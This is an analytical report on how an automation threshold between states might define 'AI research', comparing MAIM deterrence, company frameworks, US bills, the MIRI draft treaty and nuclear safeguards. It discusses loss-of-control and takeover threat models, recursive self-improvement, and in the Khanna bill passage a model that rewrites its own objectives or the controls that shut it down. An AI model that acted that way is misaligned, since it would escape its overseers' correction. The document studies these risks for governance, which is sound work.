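# Which activities count as AI research in an automation threshold between states

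## The proposed threshold and why its scope matters

An automation threshold is a level of automation in AI research that states agree, or one state declares, will trigger a response. The response might be sanctions, sabotage of the developer's computers or, in the extreme case, an armed strike on a data centre. The idea comes from a worry that once AI systems can do the work of the people who build them, each generation of models could help produce the next one sooner. A country where this happened might gain a large lead over its rivals or lose control of its AI systems.

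Every such threshold needs a scope, the set of activities it counts as AI research, and the choice of scope can determine whether a state has crossed the threshold. Any scope would include core model research, which is work on the architectures, training methods and algorithms of general-purpose AI models. There is disagreement about what else to include. Chip designers, data-centre engineers, ordinary programmers, producers of training data and safety researchers all contribute to better AI in some way, and perhaps the builders of automated laboratories in chemistry or biology do too.

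### Deterrence and "intelligence recursion"

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) gave the idea its best-known form in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They start from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it could dominate all others if it kept control, but would endanger everyone, itself included, if it lost control. They argue that rivals therefore have a motive to wreck the project before it succeeds, and also the means, because large data centres are hard to protect and most AI companies are easy to spy on. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

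Their example of an escalation ladder begins with espionage against a developer's offices, staff phones and internal messages. Covert sabotage comes next, such as degrading a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The higher rungs are open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, then physical attacks on the same sites, and finally hostilities that reach beyond AI. The authors want rivals to know these rungs in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want states to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable ones, so that saboteurs don't attack data centres that only run consumer services.

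"Superintelligence Strategy" singles out a development path called an "intelligence recursion", meaning "fully autonomous AI research and development", whereas today AI only helps human researchers. Its example is a single AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. Multiplied across 10,000 copies, that gives the developer the working pace of a million researchers. The argument doesn't depend on a gain that large, since a tenfold speed-up would already fit a decade of AI development into a year. The older term "recursive self-improvement", which politicians mostly still use, suggests one program editing itself, while the paper describes a population of AIs that together design the next generation.

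This definition separates full autonomy from mere assistance but does not specify which activities count as "AI research and development". Hendrycks and colleagues describe artificial researchers designing new models, which suggests that they mean core model research. They also name chip factories among the possible targets of covert sabotage, which shows that they think a project's success depends partly on hardware, although a target of sabotage need not be part of the trigger. They class defining escalation thresholds as a "wicked" problem, one that is open-ended and has ambiguous requirements.

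According to Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, several critics objected that MAIM cannot work because it has no red lines, meaning clear thresholds in AI development that would provoke sabotage. David Abecassis argued that even a recursion would make a poor red line, because it might finish within days or weeks and leave rivals no time to react. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND warned of premature attacks based on poor intelligence about a rival's progress, and Jason Ross Arnold warned of the danger when rivals cannot observe one another's development well. Poor intelligence is even more damaging if the agencies gathering it have not settled which activities to watch.

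Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the proposal does contain a red line. They describe a recursion as "a specific activity worth deterring", and hold that a huge fleet of AIs engineering the next generation of AI without human help would clearly warrant disruption. They reply to Abecassis that most projections have recursion taking months or years to reach superintelligence. More generally, they argue that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested it. Law also relies on inexact words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague to shape expectations, and give "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as an example. They rely on continuing talks between states to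 clarify how each would respond to particular developments.

The defence is good for the case it describes, in which no human is left anywhere in the process. It is weaker for a laboratory that has automated its model experiments but still employs people to design chips or build its clusters. With a cyberattack, the uncertainty is about the amount of damage, and both sides can see that the power grid has gone down. With automation, two states could agree on an exact level and still dispute whether a developer had reached it, because they were counting different work. Courts settle over time what "reasonable" means in a given kind of case, but rival states have no such court. A state might learn that its rival counted different activities only after committing an act of sabotage that the rival considers premature.

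### From a strategy paper to diplomacy

In 2025 this was mostly an argument among strategists. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The newsletter thezvi reprinted it a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counted 1,224 signatures. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and both companies endorsed the statement. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask for a slowdown now or propose sabotage. But pacing would need a scope,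 as deterrence does, and the signatories use "AI research" in one sentence and "AI development" in another without defining either. "Development" is usually the broader term and can include much engineering that few people would call research.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, discussed the statement in an August 2026 report. IFP calls "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies, and the first unsettled issue it lists is which AI R&D activities should fall under it. It proposes specifying the automated activities likely to pose severe risks, setting thresholds for them, and steering computing power and staff elsewhere once a developer passes one. Forecasts of full automation also leave the tasks unspecified, so an inspector could not check them without a list. IFP notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation will come by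 2028, while in a simple model from the evaluation organisation METR, AI takes over more than 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032.

Diplomats have not got as far as such a list. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to open talks between their governments on AI. Before the first round, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to seek agreement on basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The September summit produced a standing dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. The two governments even named the subject differently in their official announcements.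 The White House wrote of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for all AI, and the Chinese State Council wrote of "AI", as the quotations in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent afterwards described an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Presidents Biden and Xi had already stated in 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's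 *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* called that statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries up to that point. Both understandings concern military uses of AI. The two governments have announced nothing about how developers make AI, which is what an automation threshold would cover. Trump and Xi are due to meet once more in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

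As of early December 2026, no government appears to have adopted an automation threshold or officially stated which activities one would cover. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, came closest in tone on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that nations must "draw a line in the sand" as AI approaches the ability to build itself without human control. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports no level of automation or list of activities that would define this line. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) notes that the United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, has urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. Outside government, the signatories of the *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) want no state to permit "fully-automated recursive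 self-improvement" without the means to monitor and halt it. A few bills and a draft treaty define AI research, but none is in force.

### What AI researchers do

Most AI research is experimental, and an experiment has four steps: idea, design, running and analysis. The idea might be that a model would learn faster if it saw its training examples in a different order. To design the experiment, the researcher decides how large the test models should be, what to compare them with, how many runs are needed to tell a real effect from luck, and which score will count as success. Running it means writing the code, reserving the chips, launching the training and fixing whatever breaks. In the analysis, the researcher compares the results, judges whether the gain is real and would hold in a much larger model, and picks the next idea accordingly. Ideas that pass enough of these rounds go into the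 next full-scale model.

An AI system that took over the whole cycle would need two broad abilities, which IFP calls software engineering (writing the code that designs and runs experiments) and research taste (judging which experiments are worth trying). The evidence for rapid gains is clearer for engineering than for taste.

Nearly all of this cycle depends on other people, who build and maintain the cluster that runs the experiment, produce the training examples and design the chips. IFP's list of the abilities that matter for automating AI R&D includes hypotheses, experiments and the analysis of results, but also debugging, data gathering, the management of research teams, and "chip design and manufacturing". Using that list as a definition would give a far wider scope than using the four steps alone.

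A common measure of the combined results of all this work is effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose a developer begins the year with 100 units of computing power and algorithms of efficiency 1. By December it has bought enough chips to have 300 units, and its researchers have found a training method that reaches the same test scores with half the computation, which raises efficiency to 2. Effective compute has risen from 100 to 600. If the developer had instead bought no chips and its researchers had halved the required computation three times, efficiency would be 8 and effective compute 800. Satellite photographs would not show this larger gain, because it required no new hardware.

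The second version of the year explains why rivals worry about automated research in particular, and not only about data centre construction. The multiplication also contributes to the dispute over scope, because doubling chip performance has the same effect on the product as doubling algorithmic efficiency, although chip designers and AI researchers may work for different companies in different countries. IFP, which wants developers to report their progress in units of effective compute, also counts better training data as a component.

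### Two kinds of trigger

How much the choice of scope matters, and in which direction, depends on the form of the threshold. Under a share trigger, a developer crosses the threshold when AI does more than a stated fraction of the work in scope. With the activities in scope numbered i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the share is

S = sum(a_i × w_i) / sum(w_i)

where w_i is the amount of work in activity i and a_i is the fraction of that work that AI does. An activity trigger involves no averaging. A developer sets it off as soon as AI has automated any one activity in scope or, in a stricter version, as soon as a system able to do so exists.

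The following figures are invented. A developer does 1,000 units of work in a year, divided among six activities.

| Activity | Units of work | Fraction AI does | Units AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core model research | 200 | 95% | 190 |
| Infrastructure engineering | 250 | 90% | 225 |
| Data generation | 150 | 98% | 147 |
| Alignment research | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Chip design | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Product software | 200 | 85% | 170 |
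| All activities | 1,000 | 84.2% | 842 |

Alignment research here means work on making AI systems act as their developers intend. Suppose two states have agreed on a share trigger of 93%. Whether the developer has crossed it depends on which activities count as AI research, even though nobody disputes the figures in the table.

| Scope | Units AI does / units in scope | S | Above 93%? |
|---|---|---|---|
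| Core model research alone | 190 / 200 | 95.0% | Yes |
| Core and infrastructure | 415 / 450 | 92.2% | No |
| Core, infrastructure and data generation | 562 / 600 | 93.7% | Yes |
| All six activities | 842 / 1,000 | 84.2% | No |

The share S can rise or fall as the scope grows because it is a weighted average. Adding an activity raises S if AI does a larger fraction of that activity than of the work already in scope, and lowers it if AI does a smaller fraction. When an activity with work w and AI fraction a joins a scope of total work W, the share changes by w × (a − S) / (W + w). Adding infrastructure, at 90%, lowers the core figure below the threshold, and then adding data generation, at 98%, raises it back above. Chip design and alignment research, where people still do around half the work, lower the share most relative to the amount of work they involve.

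Under the widest scope, the delay could be long. If the developer went on to automate core model research, infrastructure, data generation and product software completely, while alignment research and chip design stayed as they are, AI would do 910 of the 1,000 units, still below the agreed threshold of 93%. No human would have any part in designing or training the models, which is very nearly the situation that Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter.

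Under an activity trigger, by contrast, adding activities to the list can make the response easier to set off but never harder, because only the most automated activity matters. Suppose an activity counts as automated once AI does 97% of it. A developer whose AI does 95% of core model research and 98% of data generation sets off the trigger only if data generation is in scope. A longer list may therefore let work of little strategic importance set off the response.

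The strategists' wording could describe either a share trigger or an activity trigger. Read literally, "fully autonomous" research and development is a share trigger set at 100%, which a developer reaches only when people no longer do any of the activities in scope. Adding an activity to the list can therefore only delay the threshold. The strategists later describe recursion as "a specific activity", which sounds more like an activity trigger. Under that kind of trigger, a longer list can cause a developer to reach the threshold sooner.

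Two honestly reported percentages for the same company can differ widely. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models write more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's codebase, while AI leads 26% of its AI R&D work. Part of the gap arises because leading a project involves more than writing code, and part because the percentages cover different kinds of work. A rival government that saw only the first figure would think the company much closer to a threshold than one that saw only the second. Neither government could check for itself because, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out, outside knowledge of the subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

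Widening the scope can therefore delay a share trigger, but it makes an activity trigger easier to set off. A state that wants to keep its own laboratories below the threshold would want a long list under a share trigger, including work that people still do, and a short list under an activity trigger. If negotiators settle the list before the kind of trigger, they will not know which of them it favors. Any list also gives developers a reason to relabel their work to suit it.

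## Four ways to define AI research, and the texts that use them

Drafters can set the scope of an automation threshold with four kinds of test. Under a list test, an activity counts if it appears on a written list. Under a purpose test, it counts if someone does it to improve AI systems. Under an effect test, it counts if it materially improves them, whatever the aim. Under an actor test, it counts if a named kind of organisation does it, or if it uses more than a stated amount of computing power.

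The tests can give different results for the same work. Suppose ten engineers at a large AI company rewrite the software that moves data between its chips. They want to cut the electricity bill, but the change also makes the company's training runs 4% faster. The rewrite meets a list test only if the list includes infrastructure software. It fails a purpose test because the aim was to save money. It meets an effect test only if a 4% speedup is material. It meets an actor test because a large AI company did it, but so would the work of the company's payroll department, unless the drafters exempt it.

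### What a rival could see from outside

To apply a list test, a rival state needs to know what a company's staff and AI systems are working on, but not why or whether the work succeeded. Job advertisements, published papers and former employees reveal a fair amount about the work. Code, project plans and cluster logs would reveal more, but the rival would have to steal them or persuade the company to share them. The weakness of lists is that they go out of date, because they miss techniques that nobody foresaw and can keep items long after they have become ordinary. The United States kept cryptography on its munitions list until 1996, which held back its use by private companies, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,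 2025).

A purpose test requires evidence of intent, such as strategy memos, budget requests or intercepted messages. Spies can sometimes get these, but a company that expects spies can write its memos to hide its intent. Much of the work also has two purposes, such as developing a coding tool that a company sells to customers and gives to its own researchers. Some of the largest contributions to AI were not intended to advance it. Engineers developed graphics processors for video games, and those processors later became the standard hardware for training neural networks.

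An effect test would eventually have covered the graphics processors, but it needs the most technical evidence. The rival would have to compare a training run that used a given change with a similar run that did not. Even the developer may lack that comparison, because a new model usually combines many changes. The evidence is also available only after the improvement has been made, which is too late for a state that wants to deter it. The word "materially" could also exclude small improvements that add up to a large one. If the drafters count only changes that raise algorithmic efficiency by at least 5%, a developer could double its efficiency through 24 separate improvements of 3% each (1.03^24 ≈ 2.03), and none of them would count.

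The actor test is the easiest to apply from a distance, because chips are expensive and large data centres use a lot of power. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is a widely used AI chip from Nvidia). But a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show whether the chips inside are being used for experiments or to serve customers. A fixed limit on computing power also becomes less restrictive as training becomes more efficient. The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and leaves runs below 10^22 unsupervised. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take only 10^22 in a little over four years, since 3^4.2 ≈ 100. Sixteen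 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, can do 10^22 operations in about a week.

### Definitions by stage and by job

People who only want to measure automation can use an inclusive definition, because no sanction follows from it. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define AI R&D as the work of "developing and improving AI systems", and they count research on safety and security as well as research on capabilities. They then go through the usual stages of generating ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results.

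"Developing and improving" could describe either a purpose or an effect, and a failed experiment counts only under the first reading. The names of the stages would fit other sciences equally well, so the definition gets its content from the detail under each stage. Designing an experiment includes writing and debugging code and generating or collecting datasets. Running one includes spreading it over many machines and watching for signs of failure, which is a good part of infrastructure engineering. Chan and colleagues don't mention building the computing cluster or designing its chips.

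They include safety research because they want to find out whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety, and they recommend that companies track the two separately. A treaty could use a similar arrangement, in which developers report on everything in the inclusive definition, divided into categories, but only some categories count towards the threshold. Both sides could then at least see how much of a disagreement came from the scope of the definition.

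Chan and colleagues also expect the tasks to change. As AI does more of the work, the remaining people may spend their time checking that it designed and ran the experiments correctly. Under a share trigger, a laboratory whose staff do only this checking would be fully automated if checking does not count as AI research, but could stay below 100% indefinitely if it does.

The AI companies' own safety frameworks mostly describe workers rather than list activities. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets one threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 sets a similar threshold at fully automating the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The lower of two thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is a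 model that helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. Under these definitions, AI research is whatever those employees do. People at the company know roughly what that includes, but a foreign government does not, and the company can change it by moving a task to another department.

All three frameworks also had a threshold for acceleration, which tests the effect on the company's progress as a whole. Anthropic's was the ability to cause a dramatic speed-up, defined as roughly thousandfold growth in effective compute in one year, or two years of progress at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. OpenAI's higher threshold included a jump of one model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Such tests don't require anyone to sort activities, but effective compute also grows when a company buys chips, so someone would still have to work out how much of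 the growth came from automated research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) likewise proposes safeguards for the point at which AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. Applying both criteria would require specifying which activities count, as well as measuring progress and working out how much of it to attribute to the agents.

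### A treaty with a standing interpreter

The MIRI draft would halt progress towards superintelligence whether people or machines did the research, so it contains a ban and no automation threshold. The ban still needs a definition of dangerous AI research, and Article VIII provides one in much more detail than any of the company frameworks.

The article begins with an effect test. It restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification of the treaty. Work that improves no model at all can therefore be in scope, if it makes cheating harder to detect. A list of four categories follows:

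- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase capability or dramatically reduce the computing power needed
- methods for training on scattered machines that would allow the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the treaty's computing limits
- advances in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or their components
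- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips

The word "includes" introduces the list, so the categories are not exhaustive. A new training method counts only if the gain is significant or dramatic, but a more efficient chip design counts however small the gain. A designer whose chip is 2% better might argue, citing the opening sentence, that it does not materially advance anything, but the article leaves unclear whether that sentence limits the list. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues describe a wider ban, on all research that "might make AIs more efficient to train". The word "might" makes the ban cover most of what a university machine-learning group tries in a year. The ban would also cover methods for running finished models, and potentially approaches outside machine learning, such as brain-inspired AI.

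Article VIII then permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, provided that the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities. The history of the field suggests that this condition would matter. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper on machine translation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. Under the treaty, a translation team doing the same work would have moved from permitted to restricted research, perhaps without noticing. The draft allows for such cases by requiring each state to set up a secure channel for reporting "inadvertent discoveries".

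Restricted research comes in two grades. States must monitor Controlled Research and open it to international review, and must prevent Banned Research. They must not help anyone else with banned work, whether by funding, teaching, publishing or hosting it. This rule is meant to cover a company in one country that employs someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. A Research Controls division, with a representative from every member state, decides which grade applies, and Article VIII gives no criterion for the decision. The division also answers questions from researchers, organisations and governments about where the boundaries lie. It can change the definition of restricted research when conditions change, using a procedure set out elsewhere in the treaty.

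The model for this is American nuclear secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made all information about making atomic weapons secret by default and let a commission decide what to release. Under that rule, a private inventor can create a state secret by accident. The courts have never resolved whether the rule is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have tested it, which concerned a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb.

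A standing interpreter would let states ask in advance whether a project counts, which the deterrence proposal gives them no way to do. They might not get an answer, because the United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the MIRI treaty, and each would prefer rulings that suited its own laboratories. An adjustable definition also creates a problem for a threshold that it does not create for a ban. If the division added data generation to the scope, a developer could cross an activity trigger that day without changing its work. States that wanted both a threshold and an interpreter would need a notice period before any new ruling took effect.

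### Bills in Congress

American legislators have mostly relied on short phrases, and one of the shortest has the harshest consequences. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill, defines superintelligence by what a system can do. The system must either match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks or be able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary does not mention AI research.

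The bill covers AI research through a list of six "precursor" traits, as Del Schlangen explained in the magazine Reason in November. A precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first on the list is an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Under this stricter version of an activity trigger, nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of the six traits.

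The phrase leaves the scope almost entirely open. "The process" might mean the whole cycle from idea to analysis, so that a system counts only when it can replace the researchers. It might also mean any part of the cycle, so that a program that picks training settings automatically would count, although researchers have used such programs for many years. "Greatly" limits "accelerate" but does not clearly apply to "automate", and the phrase does not specify how much acceleration is great. Schlangen notes that METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI use in research and development. Schlangen adds that people could reasonably disagree about whether a doubling qualifies.

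The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it. The missing definition now matters because Casar wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the broader Act. Representative Ro Khanna has a similar plan, the Human Control Over AI Act, and Stan (2026) relays his summary of it in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*. Khanna's bill would forbid recursively self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. The same restriction would apply to any model that rewrites its own core objectives or the controls that contain it and shut it down. The summary names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI as the companies the new agency would oversee, which is an actor test. It does not explain what a model must do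 to count as improving itself. Read literally, the ban might not cover a model that designs its successor, because that model has improved a different model.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) uses longer wording and imposes a milder consequence. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 25 June. It would require certain developers to report within seven days when a model proves able to "materially accelerate or automate" work on advanced AI systems. The bill names five kinds of work: research, engineering, development, improvement and evaluation. "Improvement" is broad enough to cover the other four terms, even though the wording looks like a list test. "Evaluation" includes much of what safety researchers do, and "engineering" probably includes work on the software that runs training. It is less clear whether the bill covers chip design. Its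 definition of artificial intelligence extends to systems developed in "physical hardware", so a lawyer could argue that designing an AI chip is engineering an AI system. The bill's definitions section covers seven terms but does not define research.

Other words in the same clause narrow it considerably. The model must show the ability "when unprompted", so a model that runs experiments on its developer's instructions might fall outside the clause, although companies normally use AI for research this way. The developer must also know or reasonably believe that the development could have serious implications for national security or public safety, and a rival government could not establish from outside what a developer believes. The duty to report also applies only to developers that the Secretary of Commerce has designated. The Secretary's criteria for designation must give particular weight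 to whether a model can do the things the bill makes reportable, so a model's skill at AI research would help determine which developers must report as well as what they report.

A developer that read the AI Incident Reporting Act too broadly would send the government an unnecessary report, while reading it too narrowly would risk a fine of up to $2 million a day. Legislators can tolerate loose wording when these are the consequences, and correct it later through regulations. Misreading an automation threshold could be more serious, because a state that read it too broadly might sabotage a rival's data centre.

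The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would only collect information. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan announced it in a press release on 29 August. Developers that sign testing agreements with the government would have to disclose, on request, how far they had used AI for "research on or development of" the model under test. The bill does not elaborate on that phrase. Officials could obtain any metric of this use that the developer already keeps in the ordinary course of business, an estimate of how much of the use had no human review, and the method behind the estimate. Each company would in effect decide for itself what counts, so officials could not safely add up or compare the figures. They could still learn from the answers how companies draw the line in practice, which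 would help anyone drafting a stricter text.

### A clause from nuclear safeguards

Arms controllers have defined a field of research before. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approved a Model Additional Protocol, which gives its inspectors more information about states' nuclear activities. States that adopt it must declare certain research on the nuclear fuel cycle even when no nuclear material is involved, and Article 18 defines that research.

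The definition has three parts. First, the work must be "specifically related" to developing a process or system. Second, the process or system must concern a listed part of the fuel cycle: conversion or enrichment of nuclear material, fuel fabrication, reactors, critical facilities (small experimental assemblies that sustain a chain reaction), reprocessing of spent fuel, or treatment of certain kinds of waste. Third, the definition excludes theoretical and basic scientific research, as well as work on medical, agricultural, hydrological and industrial radioisotope applications, health and environmental effects, and improved maintenance.

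Under Article 2, the duty to declare listed research also depends on the state's involvement. A state must declare all listed research that it funds, authorises or controls, but it must declare purely private research only on enrichment, reprocessing and waste treatment, the areas closest to weapons material.

A drafter could copy the form directly and define AI research as work specifically related to developing the architectures and training algorithms of general-purpose models, the data that trains them, or the software that runs their training. The definition would exclude theory, the use of finished models in medicine or agriculture, and the maintenance of existing clusters. The maintenance exclusion is particularly helpful because it separates keeping a system running from improving it, and much infrastructure engineering is the former.

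The exclusion of basic science would transfer less well to AI. A new result in nuclear physics can't be used to enrich uranium until somebody builds a plant, which takes years and leaves traces that inspectors can look for, whereas a new idea about training can be tested within days on existing chips. The nuclear list is also fairly stable, because the fuel cycle follows from the chemistry and physics of uranium and plutonium, while the steps in building an AI model have changed several times in a decade. A clause modelled on Article 18 would therefore need a way to update its list, such as the interpreter in the MIRI draft, and probably a narrower exclusion for theory. It would still improve on the American bills, since a laboratory could read it and tell roughly which of its activities were covered.

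### The disputed activities in each text

The activities these texts exclude matter as much as the ones they list. Chan and colleagues include safety research in AI R&D, while IFP in effect excludes it. Under IFP's pacing proposal, a developer that passed a threshold would free staff and computing power for safety research, work on society's resilience, running existing models for customers, and new applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Developers could hardly move resources there if those activities counted towards the same threshold. IFP leaves open whether the rest of the scope should depend on the speed of the research or the kind of capability it aims at.

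In the table, "silent" means the wording doesn't name the activity or clearly imply whether it counts. The row for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act covers only the Act's trait about automating AI research.

| Text | Chip design | Infrastructure engineering | Ordinary software | Data generation | Alignment research | Science in other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Silent | Partly included | Silent | Included | Included | Silent |
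| MIRI draft, Article VIII (Scher and colleagues) | Included | Included if it helps training escape monitoring | Silent | Silent | Silent | Excluded unless it advances general capabilities |
| IFP proposal for pacing | Silent | Silent | New AI applications excluded | Silent | Excluded | AI applications excluded |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Silent | Probably included | Silent | Silent | Evaluation included | Silent |
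| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Reason) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Summary of Khanna's bill (Stan) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

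## Chip design and manufacture

Of the legal texts and proposals compared so far, only the MIRI draft clearly includes chips, and it restricts research on both their design and their fabrication. Listing "chip design" without further detail would be ambiguous, because the term can mean four kinds of work that different companies do in different countries.

- **Processor architecture** means deciding what a chip will compute, how to divide it into blocks and how data will move between them. Nvidia does this for most AI chips, while Google and OpenAI also have designs of their own. Engineers write the result as register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which describes what the circuit computes and stores on each tick of its clock.
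- **Circuit layout and verification** turn that code into a pattern of transistors and wires and check that it will behave as intended. The company then sends the pattern to a factory, a step called tape-out.
- **Fabrication processes** are the methods for making transistors on silicon. TSMC in Taiwan leads this work.
- **Manufacturing equipment** is the machinery inside the factories, such as the lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML that print the finest patterns.

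The design work alone is slow and expensive. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) estimates that bringing a leading chip to market costs well over $400 million and takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months. Verification often accounts for more than half of the cost, because engineers cannot patch a chip after manufacture and each tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars.

### AlphaChip and its critics

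Layout software has placed and wired most of a chip's small components automatically for decades, but engineers still arranged the large blocks, such as memories, by hand. Google researchers developed a machine-learning program to automate that step. It places the blocks one at a time on a grid, then receives a reward based on estimates of wire length, component density and wiring congestion. Over many attempts, it learns which arrangements score well. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) reported in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* that the program took under six hours to do work that had taken engineers months, with results as good as theirs or better.

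Google later named the program AlphaChip. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, Google has used its layouts in three successive generations of its AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, with wiring 3.2% shorter than in the human engineers' versions, and 25 blocks of the later Trillium chip, with wiring 6.2% shorter.

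Other chip-design researchers were not persuaded. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, since revised) compared AlphaChip with human experts and with simulated annealing, a much older method in which a program makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps the improvements. Both the human experts and simulated annealing did better than AlphaChip and used far less computing power.

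Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the critics had not run the method as published. They said the critics had skipped pre-training (in which AlphaChip practises on earlier chips), used a twentieth as many experience-gathering processes, stopped training too early and chosen test chips unlike modern ones. Cheng and colleagues then repeated the study with about ten times as many of those processes, twice as many training rounds, Google's own pre-trained model and more modern test chips, and reached the same conclusion. They add that, as of November 2025, Google had not released all the data and code behind the 2021 paper.

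Google's best evidence is that it manufactured chips with these layouts. *That Chip Has Sailed* dates the first tape-out of a TPU using them to August 2020, and reports that the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts because it could not take unnecessary risks. This is good evidence that the layouts worked, but it does not establish that a well-tuned older program would have done worse. The public tests favour the critics on that point. The dispute suggests that the effect test would be hard to apply. Specialists with access to much of the code have argued for years about whether one program improved one step of chip design, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have less information.

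### What AI agents can do in 2026

AlphaChip did a single task. Newer systems are agents built on language models that write RTL code, run the industry's design tools, read the error reports and try again. Krishna and colleagues at the start-up Verkor gave their agent a 219-word description of a simple processor. Twelve hours later it had produced a complete layout with a clock rate of 1.48 GHz and roughly the performance of a cheap Intel processor from 2011. Nobody manufactured the chip. The agent was also poor at architecture, and at one point it began a major redesign to fix a speed problem without looking for a simpler cause. Krishna and colleagues concluded that experienced architects would still have to guide such systems.

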